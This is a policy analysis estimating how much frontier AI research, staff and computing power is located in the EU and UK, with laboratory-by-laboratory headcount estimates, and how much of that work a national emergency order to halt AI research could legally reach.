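# Frontier AI research and computing power in the EU and the UK, and how much of it emergency law could reach

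## Deciding what counts as AI research located in Europe

Some of the people who build the world's most capable AI systems work in London, Paris and a few other European cities. Most of the computers they use are in the United States, and many of their employers are headquartered there. How much AI research happens in Europe therefore depends on whether one counts the people, the computers or the companies. The choice matters to any government that wants to know what an order to halt research would stop.

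Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A trained model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them and enough suitable chips can run the model. Training produces the weights by adjusting the numbers little by little over an enormous amount of material. Inference means running the finished model. Both need compute, short for computing power, which comes from data centres full of specialised chips, most famously Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). Laboratories use some of their compute to serve customers and some, called research compute, to develop models.

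An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. Automated AI research is AI development in which AI systems form ideas, write code, run experiments and read the results, with or without a person directing them. Running an agent is inference, but the experiments it launches are often training runs, and the two can take place in different buildings.

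### How much of the work AI systems already do

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published a prototype "R&D Automation Index" in September 2026. It rates the company's research tasks on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL3, the AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026), Anthropic put 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. It put more than 90 per cent at AL3 or above and none at AL5. Around 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time.

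OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, instead measures how much research work its agents do. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. But people still directed the work. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

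Both companies' figures are self-reported. Anthropic built its index from internal records, including Slack messages, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) noted, and OpenAI calls its own measurements preliminary. The two figures can't be averaged, because one is a share of tasks and the other a ratio of hours. The available figures for hours aren't comparable either. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that interactive agent hours outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1 in August, but that ratio covers the whole company, including sales and contracts. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, had warned in March that the existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect the actual extent of automation, and proposed other measures, such as capital's share of research spending.

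One outside check comes from METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, 2026). METR discloses at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

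Skeptics pointed to the redactions. *Iron Makes Iron* (Hyperdimensional, 2026) recounts that some also attribute the gains to fast-growing spending on compute. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That answers much of the objection, but perhaps not all of it, because a laboratory also uses compute for small experiments and for running the agents themselves. The 1.9 figure is less certain than the simpler finding, shared by METR and both companies, that AI systems do a large and growing part of the work and people still direct it.

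### Why a government might order a halt

An emergency order is a binding instruction that a government issues under crisis powers, in this case to stop or limit AI research. The main argument for one is that if each model helps to build the next, new models arrive sooner. Rodriguez points out that each round then leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it is used to build another. At its extreme, this process becomes recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) said that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. The warnings have since become more official. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, though Zinner (2026),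 in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, stresses that the company based this on the models it expects, not those it has. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build its successors, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that quotes him at length. Pachocki and Amodei were asking for ordinary laws, which take time to pass. A government that believed the warnings and had no such law would look to its emergency powers. Not everyone thinks it should. *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee, supports laws that keep humans in control but expresses the fear that alarm about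 self-improvement is leading to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a sickness.

The effect of an order would depend heavily on its wording. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the week that followed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2 per cent, but work on other models used about 85 per cent of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. A ban on one named model would probably also shift most of the computing power to other work.

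### A researcher in London and her agents

A research project has at least five parts that can be in different places: the people who direct it, the chips it runs on, the weights, the company that controls it, and the electricity supply. An order's territorial reach covers the people, premises and machines it can bind because they are inside the territory, so each part has to be checked separately.

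Suppose a researcher in London starts a dozen agents to test variations on a training method. The agents run in a cloud region in Virginia, a group of linked data centres in one area that customers can use from anywhere. Her employer is the British subsidiary of a company registered in Delaware. The British government then orders a halt.

An emergency order reaches a researcher working in Europe. Officials can visit her office, and she breaks the law if she carries on. The order directly stops her from giving new instructions, but AI agents already running will continue until they finish or someone cancels them, so a careful order would tell her to cancel them before she logs off. It can't bind her colleague in California, who could start them again.

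Chips in other countries are out of reach of British emergency powers. Parliament can make rules about conduct abroad, but the UK's power to enforce them normally stops at its border, so a British inspector could not enter a data centre in Virginia and shut it down.

The agents' weights have to be where the chips are, so in this case they are also in Virginia. If the company keeps another copy in a British data centre to serve British customers, an order could seize or freeze that copy without affecting her experiments.

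**The company** is only partly in Britain. The subsidiary, its bank account and its lease are there, but the parent, which decides whether the project continues, is not. The parent might comply anyway to protect its British business, but an estimate of legal reach shouldn't count that commercial pressure as enforcement.

**The electricity.** The data centre draws its power in Virginia. A British order could turn off the lights in the London office.

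The order would therefore reach one part fully and another partly. In the reverse case, the researcher is in San Francisco and the chips are in Britain. The same order would reach the chips, their power supply and any weights loaded on them, but none of the people. Work would stop at once and would not resume until the company found capacity for it in another region.

In the first case, each day of the researcher's labour comes with 3.1 agent-workdays in Virginia at OpenAI's ratio, so London has about 24 per cent of the work by hours (1 out of 4.1). Measured by who directs the work, London has nearly all of it, because she chose the experiments and will judge the results. Both measures are valid, but the second is closer to how much would stall if she went home. More would stall than the hours suggest because many of the longer tasks need someone to step in, and her colleagues have little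 attention to spare. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical staff at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, and a colleague who took over her dozen agents would have to neglect some of their own. If the share of work at AL4 keeps rising and interventions become rarer, stopping the researcher will halt less and less of the work, and the location of the chips will matter more.

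### Where the machines stand and who owns them

The best-known attempt to map AI computing power by country is *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), by researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Australian National University. It lists every cloud region that six large American and Chinese providers were running in October 2023, and notes which of them offered GPUs. There were 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of the regions offered GPUs. The researchers mapped them because they expected location to matter legally. They argue that a state can impose its rules more easily on machines inside its borders than on machines outside them, where enforcement is difficult and other states may contest it.

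The census counts regions rather than chips, so a region with a few hundred GPUs counts the same as one with tens of thousands. Providers treat chip numbers as highly confidential. None of the ten experts interviewed could or would give a figure, though they generally agreed that American regions probably hold more chips of any given type. The census also leaves out Google's own AI chips and companies' own private clusters, and it is three years old. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported that a later count by the Oxford group found 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, across 33 countries, only 24 of which had equipment for training.

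Location is only one way to decide which country compute belongs to. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, separates three levels: the amount of AI compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. The answer often differs between levels. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a review of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, estimated that American companies operate 48 per cent of them when weighted by investment. The label "sovereign" doesn't show which country compute belongs to either, since Stanford HAI, a university institute, lists the American companies Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI among the sellers of sovereign AI products.

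An order to stop work depends first on location. If an American company runs a data centre in Frankfurt, German officials can go there and have it shut down, whoever owns it. The US government can also act through ownership, by instructing the company at home. That power is of little use to a European government in the opposite case, when a French company rents chips in Texas. The French government can order the company to stop using the chips, but can't shut them down. Published figures often don't separate location from ownership. For example, the Tony Blair Institute writes that the United States and China "control" over 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, but that sentence doesn't make clear whether an American-owned site in Dublin counts as American or Irish.

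### Which Europe

The territory covered is the 27 member states of the European Union plus the United Kingdom. The EU and the UK have separate legal systems, and EU measures have had no automatic force in Britain since Brexit. Switzerland is outside this territory. So are Norway and Iceland, which are easier to misclassify because they belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to them and Liechtenstein. New EU market rules apply in those three countries only after a joint committee adds them to the EEA agreement, a process too slow for an overnight order.

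Published totals for "Europe" seldom follow these lines. Companies like to report on Europe as a whole, or on "EMEA", which throws in the Middle East and Africa. Even careful academic work can slip. Lehdonvirta and colleagues print a line headed "EU27 total" with 34 cloud regions, 11 of them with GPUs, but the member states in their own table don't add up to that:

| | Cloud regions | Of which with GPUs |
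|---|---|---|
| The ten EU states listed, added up | 29 | 9 |
| Switzerland | 3 | 1 |
| Norway | 1 | 0 |
| Turkey | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the four lines above | 34 | 11 |
| Printed "EU27 total" | 34 | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 2 |

The match holds for every chip type in the table, and the individual countries add up to the correct world total, so someone most likely summed continental Europe without Britain and labelled the result EU27. Using the printed EU27 line, the EU and the UK have 13 cloud regions with GPUs, but using the country figures, they have 11.

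## Counting the frontier research teams in the United Kingdom

Roughly 350 to 1,600 people in the United Kingdom work on frontier AI models, and 800 is a reasonable working figure. The range is wide because the laboratories mostly announce staff totals, which include salespeople, lawyers and support staff, so estimating the number of researchers takes some guesswork.

The count also needs a rule for who is a researcher. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes the rule used by Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information. Zeki counts research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff", a title that some laboratories give to almost anyone who writes code. It leaves out managers, executives, interns, customer-facing staff and non-technical staff.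 Leaving out managers is a flaw when judging an emergency order, because a research director who chooses the experiments matters more than most of the engineers who run them. But there are few such directors, and the rule otherwise works. The figures below apply it only to people who work on frontier models or on tools for building them, which excludes, for example, a DeepMind chemist who uses AI to study enzymes.

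### Google DeepMind

Most of Britain's frontier researchers work for Google DeepMind, which began as a London start-up in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2014. It builds Gemini, Google's main family of models. In February 2026, City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* and Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* both put DeepMind's UK workforce at around 2,000. Both articles are about OpenAI and mention the figure only in passing, so it may well come from the same source.

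DeepMind Technologies Limited's accounts for 2019 to 2024 give no headcount, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch's *What will DeepMind Technologies Limited's reported average UK headcount for FY2027 be*. British companies of this size normally report their average number of employees, but other companies in Google's parent group, Alphabet, formally employ DeepMind's staff and charge it for them, so its accounts list those charges instead. FutureSearch puts the UK workforce at 1,000 to 2,000.

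The charges, which came to £1.01 billion in 2024, narrow this down a little. That is about £500,000 a head for 2,000 people, or about £1 million a head for 1,000. City AM cites pay data in which senior AI engineers at Google in the UK are working towards packages worth well over £1 million. An average of £1 million across all staff, including juniors and administrators, would be surprising, so the true number is probably well above 1,000. This is only a rough check, because the charges are two years old and may cover some people outside the UK.

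Around 300 London staff have backed the union drive, and FutureSearch writes that a recognised union could represent up to 1,000 workers. But Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google and the organisers disagree about which staff belong in the bargaining unit, which makes the 1,000 unreliable as a headcount.

Public figures don't show how many of DeepMind's British staff do research or how many of those work on Gemini, so we have to assume both shares. We assume that 50 to 75 per cent of its UK staff are researchers or engineers in Zeki's sense, because the laboratory also needs recruiters, lawyers, product managers and people to run the building. We also assume that 50 to 75 per cent of those researchers and engineers work on frontier models. This second share has probably risen. Former and current staff told Nolan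 that the laboratory has organised itself more tightly around Gemini, and the Financial Times reported in July that DeepMind had reassigned most of the people who wrote the original AlphaFold paper on predicting protein shapes, some of them to Gemini projects. But DeepMind is also gaining people in robotics and in machine learning for science, which would lower that share.

Multiplying the low ends of the ranges gives 250 people (1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), and multiplying the high ends gives 1,125 (2,000 × 0.75 × 0.75). The midpoints give 586, or about 600.

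The word "automated" can also mislead. DeepMind agreed with the British government to open its first automated research laboratory in the UK in 2026, and anyone searching for automated AI research in Britain will soon find it. The UK government's *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth* describes a place where robots and Gemini help researchers look for new superconductors, which is materials science done with AI. An order to stop AI research would not cover the laboratory unless the order was carelessly drafted.

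### AlphaEvolve

DeepMind has also produced one of the clearest early cases of AI speeding up the training of AI. AlphaEvolve, which it announced in May 2025, improves computer programs by trial and selection. An engineer supplies a working program and a test that scores it automatically. Gemini models propose changes to the code, and the system runs and scores each new version. It stores the best versions, which the models draw on for their next proposals. The loop can run for thousands of rounds without anyone reading the code. It only works where a machine can do the scoring, so it suits questions of speed much better than questions such as whether a research idea is interesting.

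*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) described how Google used the system of that name on its own infrastructure. The system found a better way of dividing up the work in one kernel, a small program that tells the chips how to carry out a single operation, in this case multiplying large matrices in Gemini's training. This made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The two figures are consistent if the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of the training time, since a 23 per cent speed-up saves about 19 per cent of the kernel's own time. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power worldwide.

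One per cent is small, but the saving in engineers' time was more impressive. The paper reports that this kind of kernel tuning went from months of work to days. However, the paper is a company's account of its own tool, with no outside check on the Gemini figures. In November 2025 a group that included the mathematician Terence Tao published AlphaEvolve's results on 67 mathematical problems, and a month later Google's cloud business began offering the system to selected customers.

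How the work is spread across countries affects how much of it an order in London could stop. The AlphaEvolve paper lists its authors under Google DeepMind as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the work was done in Britain. Even if all of it was, the faster kernel is now part of Google's code and would stay there. Engineers in California can run AlphaEvolve on new problems without help from the people who wrote it. Sending the original team home would slow development of the next version, but not use of the current one.

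### What moved to Mountain View

On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, stepped down as its chief executive and became chairman of the laboratory and chief scientist of Alphabet. Google didn't appoint a successor. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over DeepMind's daily operations and now reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis works in London and Kavukcuoglu in Mountain View, California, where Google has its headquarters.

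Kavukcuoglu had already moved from London to California within the previous year, and oversight of Gemini moved with him, according to The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California*. Insider.gr's *Google*, citing the Financial Times, adds that he leads development of Gemini 4 and works alongside Google co-founder Sergey Brin. On this account, the August announcement mostly made official an arrangement already in place.

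Google disputes that power has shifted. A spokesperson told Nolan that Hassabis and much of DeepMind's leadership would stay in London, and that the laboratory would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. Three DeepMind engineers, speaking anonymously, told her the opposite, and one of them called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend." Many senior people still work in London and presumably choose most of the experiments their own teams run, but the person who decides what Gemini 4 will be, and which teams get computing power for it, works in California.

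The change puts the laboratory's top decision-maker beyond the reach of a British order but leaves the rest of the laboratory about as reachable as before. In 2024, an order served on DeepMind's London office would have reached the man who ran the laboratory. His successor, in Mountain View, could now reassign the halted projects to other teams the same day. The researchers themselves haven't moved, at least not in numbers that anyone has reported.

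Departures from DeepMind do not necessarily mean that the United Kingdom has fewer frontier researchers. By Zeki's count, DeepMind's share of the research and engineering staff hired by major laboratories in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26, but this was largely because competitors began to recruit. Worldwide, DeepMind still hires about two people in these roles for every one who leaves. Those who leave may also stay in the same city. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, joined Anthropic in June with two London colleagues from the same project. If they stayed in London, they now count under a different laboratory and the national total is unchanged.

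### OpenAI

The public record is much better for OpenAI. The company opened its London office in mid-2023, as ITPro reported in *'A huge vote of confidence'*, and its British subsidiary files accounts that include a headcount.

| Date | People at OpenAI in the UK | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 55 | company accounts |
| July 2025 | about 100 | press report |
| 2025 | 110 | company accounts, average over the year |
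| February 2026 | about 30, researchers only | company announcement |
| April 2026 | about 200 | company announcement |

City AM's *OpenAI* (2025) gives the figure for July 2025, Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026) gives the average for 2025, and RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* gives the total for April 2026. The figures of 110 and 200 don't conflict, because an average over a year of fast growth is lower than the number at the end of it.

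The February figure of about 30 covers only OpenAI's researchers in London. *UK set for jobs boost* (Laleye, 2026) gave "over 30 employees" as the size of the whole London team, although the accounts show an average of 110 for the year before. RTÉ lists research, engineering, customer support, policy and sales among the jobs of the 200, so counting them all as researchers overstates the research team by a factor of between two and seven. This mistake is easier to make than Laleye's and distorts an estimate more.

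The higher factor, seven, is about the ratio of 200 staff to 30 researchers. The lower factor comes from the accounts. OpenAI UK spent £117.8 million on research and development in 2025, which was 45 per cent of its total costs of about £261 million (revenue of £293 million less pre-tax profit of £31.7 million). If the same share of the 200 staff did research or engineering, there would be 90 of them. The real number is probably lower, because researchers cost much more than their colleagues. Staff costs averaged £2.3 million a head, most of it in shares, and Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) notes that the largest packages go to those who develop the most advanced models. Still, 30 may be too low, since it could leave out engineers whom Zeki would include.

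Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in February that the London researchers were contributing to Codex, the company's coding agent, and to the GPT-5.2 model, and that they would go on to "own key components" of its frontier research. The company specified data, evaluation (testing what models can do), alignment (getting them to do what their developers intend) and reliability. Codex matters most here because a better coding agent speeds up the company's research as well as its customers' work. But "contributing to" is vague, and OpenAI made the announcement with a government minister's public support. Thirty people could be responsible for an important part of Codex or for a few features.

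The accounts are more informative about who directs the work. OpenAI UK carries out research and other services for its American parent, which reimburses its costs and adds a margin. The subsidiary can therefore make a profit while the group as a whole loses billions, as Világgazdaság notes. Because the £293 million is a transfer from the parent, it indicates very little about how many British customers use ChatGPT. Legally, the London office is a contractor with its parent as the only client, and a British order would bind only the London office.

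OpenAI's European headquarters are in Dublin, but its largest research group outside the United States is in London.

### Anthropic

Anthropic had more than 200 people in London in April 2026, according to CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees* (2026). Pip White, who runs its business in northern Europe, called the city one of its "most important research and commercial hubs outside the US." Her description covers both research and commercial staff, with no separate count for either.

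Anthropic had about 5,300 employees worldwide on 30 September, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The 200 in London would be just under 4 per cent of that, though the London figure is five months older and has probably grown. Without a breakdown of the London staff, the best available estimate uses OpenAI's proportions, since the two offices were about the same size in the same month. Applying OpenAI's range of 15 to 45 per cent gives 30 to 90 researchers. The arrival of Jumper's group suggests that Anthropic is serious about hiring senior scientists who live in Britain, so the lower figure may already be out of date.

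Both companies then announced much larger offices near King's Cross station, where DeepMind also has its building. OpenAI's is to have 544 seats and open in 2027, and Anthropic's has room for 800. Eastern Eye's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's push to make London their next big base* puts the current staff at around 200 each. Together they had about 400 people in London in April, of whom perhaps 60 to 180 did research. The combined total of 1,344 seats reflects the companies' hopes for growth rather than their current headcount, and some of the new desks will go to people who sell software.

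### Microsoft and the start-ups

Less is public about Microsoft than about any of the other laboratories. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, announced in April 2024 that the division he led, Microsoft AI, would open a London hub to work on language models and the tools for building them. Jordan Hoffmann, a former DeepMind researcher, was to run it. Microsoft gave no headcount. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that Microsoft's superintelligence team is among those taking DeepMind's share of European hires. A rough guess of 20 to 100 researchers in Britain seems fair.

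Recursive Superintelligence is a small company whose whole purpose is to automate research. Its investor GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* describes a plan for a system that runs experiments on itself, identifies its own limitations, writes its own benchmarks and rewrites its own code. The first goal is a system with the ability of "50,000 PhDs", which would be applied to the science of AI before anything else. GV, Google's venture capital arm, helped to lead a $650 million funding round for the company, so its enthusiasm should be discounted. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reports that the company had not published any concrete technical results when it made its plans public in May 2026.

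The stronger evidence suggests that Recursive Superintelligence is a British company with people in both London and San Francisco. The World Economic Forum's *Recursive Superintelligence* lists it under San Francisco. Pratty (2026), in *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m*, calls it London-based and dates its incorporation to about December 2025. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) specifies that it incorporated in London and has offices there. Incorporation is the better evidence because it is a matter of legal record, whereas "based in" has no fixed meaning. GV mentions hiring in both cities. One of the leaders, Tim Rocktäschel, is a professor at University College London. The other, Richard Socher, is the chief executive and was previously chief scientist at the American software company Salesforce. A British order could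 bind the British company, but part of the team is outside Britain, and the company could still have an American holding company above it. It had about 20 people in April and fewer than 30 in May, spread over the two cities.

David Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence in London this year after nearly 13 years at DeepMind, where he led work on the game-playing system AlphaGo. The company's first funding round raised $1.1 billion and valued it at $5.1 billion. Silver specializes in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying things and getting a score for the outcome. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, the company wants to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Its place in a count of frontier laboratories is debatable because it isn't trying to build a better chatbot. It belongs in the count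 if an order is meant to stop systems that could improve themselves, but might not if the order listed particular kinds of model.

Its recruits also show how quickly staff lists go out of date. On 27 August Nolan described Wojciech Czarnecki, formerly of DeepMind, as chief technology officer of a company called Fundamental. Eleven days later Kahn named him among the people joining Silver.

### The range

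The OpenAI and Anthropic figures date from the spring, and both companies have grown since. Zeki finds that worldwide research and engineering staff grow by about 97 per cent a year at OpenAI and 152 per cent at Anthropic. If their London teams grew at the same rates, OpenAI's 30 researchers in February would be about 53 by December, and Anthropic's low estimate of 30 in April would be about 56. The table rounds both to 55. The high figures apply the same growth to the estimates of 90, and the low figures assume no growth. The numbers for Microsoft and the start-ups are allowances based only on what is set out above. The total leaves out Meta's London group.

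| Laboratory | Latest UK staff figure | Who directs frontier work | Frontier researchers: low | Working figure | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 2,000 (February 2026) | Mountain View, with many senior staff in London | 250 | 600 | 1,125 |
| OpenAI | about 200 (April 2026) | San Francisco | 30 | 55 | 140 |
| Anthropic | over 200 (April 2026) | San Francisco | 30 | 55 | 170 |
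| Microsoft AI | none published | United States | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Recursive | under 30, including San Francisco (May 2026) | London and San Francisco | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Ineffable | none published | London | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| **Total** | | | **340** | **795** | **1,605** |

DeepMind accounts for about three quarters of the working figure and most of its uncertainty. A reliable count of DeepMind's Gemini staff in London would improve the estimate more than exact figures for all the other teams combined.

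The UK's share of the world's researchers can be estimated from Zeki's count of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Zeki includes them whatever they work on, so the British figure must include DeepMind's roboticists and biologists. On the same assumptions, the four large laboratories have between 580 and 1,910 such people in the UK, with about 1,100 as the working figure. That is 3 to 9 per cent of Zeki's total, or about 5 per cent on the working figure. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because Zeki covers only ten companies and may miss some of their staff, since it relies on public information.

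## Counting the frontier research teams in the European Union

The European Union has fewer frontier researchers than Britain, and more than half of them work for Mistral, a company in Paris. Mistral's models are well behind the best American ones, so the EU's count depends on how strictly one defines "frontier".

### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample founded Mistral in 2023. Mensch came from Google DeepMind, while Lacroix and Lample had been in Meta's AI division since 2014, according to Contrary Research. The company trains general-purpose language models and publishes the weights of most of them. The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026) says it is a fraction of the size of OpenAI or Anthropic and markets itself to Europeans who don't want to rely on American or Chinese suppliers. Its pitch became stronger this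 summer when the US government ordered Anthropic to disable foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models.

Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at Mistral AI?* put Mistral's worldwide headcount at about 1,019 in March 2026, while TrueUp, which tracks technology jobs, gives 700. The Revelio number was probably too high for March, because Revelio also lists 95 employees for 2023, whereas Mistral dates its 100th employee to 30 September 2024. But the company has kept hiring, so 1,019 is a sensible upper estimate for today.

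Some of these people work outside the EU. Mistral operates in 20 countries and plans to treble its staff in Singapore, according to The Business Times' *Mistral raises record 3 billion euros in Samsung-led round*. Of the Mistral vacancies listed by TrueUp, 69 per cent are in France, 10 per cent in the United States and 8 per cent in Singapore. If the staff are distributed like the vacancies, between 69 and 82 per cent of them work in the EU, depending on how many of the remaining 13 per cent are there.

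The same vacancies give a rough idea of what share of staff build models. About 16 per cent mention PyTorch, a software library widely used to train them. Around 47 per cent mention large language models, but that must include many engineers who install Mistral's products for customers. The true share is probably between the two. That range happens to be very close to the 15 to 45 per cent used for OpenAI and Anthropic in London.

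Multiplying the low ends of the three ranges gives 77 people (700 × 0.69 × 0.16), the high ends 393 (1,019 × 0.82 × 0.47), and the midpoints about 200. These figures leave out the staff of Emmi AI, an Austrian company that Mistral bought in May. Journal du Net's *A son premier sommet, Mistral se mue en full-stack AI company* describes Emmi's speciality as turning physics simulators into AI models, which helps Airbus design aircraft but doesn't improve language models.

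### How far behind the frontier Mistral is

Mistral previewed its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and made it generally available in November. Mistral (2026) says the model has 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, of which 52 billion are active at a time. The company trained it from scratch in two months on about 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, according to *La start-up française Mistral AI dévoile un aperçu de Mistral Large 4*.

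The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into a single "Intelligence Index". On version 5.0.2 of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives Large 4 a score of 26. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* has the same 26 for Large 4 and sets it beside the other developers' models:

| Model | Developer | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
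| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 32 |
| **Mistral Large 4** | **Mistral** | **26** |

Different versions of the index use different scales, so Mistral's 38 from October can't be compared with Gemini's 59. In October, on version 4.3.2, the preview of Large 4 scored 38.4 and GPT-6 Astra 52.7, as Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4* reported. Mistral then had 73 per cent of Astra's score, and on the current version it has 46 per cent. The percentage fell because Artificial Analysis changed the index, not because the model got worse. Even within one version the points have no natural unit, so 26 against 57 doesn't mean that Large 4 can do 46 per cent of Astra's work.

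Results on single tests matter more for judging whether a model could help to automate AI research. The two tests in the comparison that are closest to a research agent's work are Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which an agent works through a computer's command line, and DeepSWE, which tests software engineering. Journal du Net reports that Large 4 scored 22.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Astra scored 59.6 per cent. The gap was smaller on DeepSWE, where Large 4 scored 61.7 per cent and Astra 74.1 per cent.

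Large 4 does beat Astra on some other tests. It scores about 16 per cent on a test of legal work, where Astra scores 5 per cent. On a cybersecurity test it scores 82 per cent and Astra scores zero, but Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that Astra declined some of the tasks, so that result is weak evidence of which model is more able.

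Six months to a year seems a fair guess for Mistral's lag behind the best closed models, although the available comparisons use different tests. Epoch AI finds that the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. Several Chinese models with published weights score higher than Mistral's Large 4, so its lag is probably longer than that. Before Large 4 came out, Forbes Croatia's *Kako je francuski Mistral mimo Amerike uspio izgraditi AI carstvo* noted that Mistral's best model would score lower on one popular benchmark than a version of Claude released nine months earlier.

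Epoch AI also reports that US organisations have developed every model at the frontier since 2023. People in Europe may still have worked on these models, because Epoch AI assigns each one to the country of the organisation behind it. Gemini, for example, counts as American wherever its developers work.

### An order against Mistral alone

If the French government ordered only Mistral to stop its research, it could halt nearly all of the company's model development within a day or so. Its reach would be unusually good because Mistral's headquarters, most of its staff and the chips that trained Large 4 are in the EU, and the people who decide what to build next work in Paris.

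The effect on the frontier would be close to zero. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI would lose no researchers and no chips, and, as far as anyone knows, none of them depends on Mistral's models. Mistral's customers could switch to Chinese models that score higher.

The order could not recall Large 4 either, because copies of its weights are already outside the company, as Mistral intended. In Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, Pierre Stock, a senior scientist at Mistral, argues that publishing the weights guarantees that nobody can ever cut off access to the model, since copies will be all over the internet.

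The main reason to include Mistral anyway is that it would be the obvious place for the American laboratories' European researchers to go if a halt covered only those laboratories' offices. A weaker reason is that Mistral might catch up. Its earlier Medium 3.5 scores only 5 on the current index, so Large 4 was a big step, and Mistral made that step with few chips. But the American laboratories are also advancing, and they have far more money. Forbes Croatia pointed out in the spring that they were ready to spend more in a year than the roughly $3.1 billion Mistral had raised in its lifetime. Mistral raised another €3 billion in September, which roughly doubles its total but doesn't change the comparison much.

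### Meta in Paris and London

Meta, then called Facebook, opened an AI research laboratory in Paris in 2015. The laboratory's best-known product was the first Llama language model, which Meta released to researchers in February 2023 and which soon leaked to the public. Lample and Lacroix co-wrote the Llama paper and left within a few months to start Mistral. By 2025 most of their co-authors had left Meta too.

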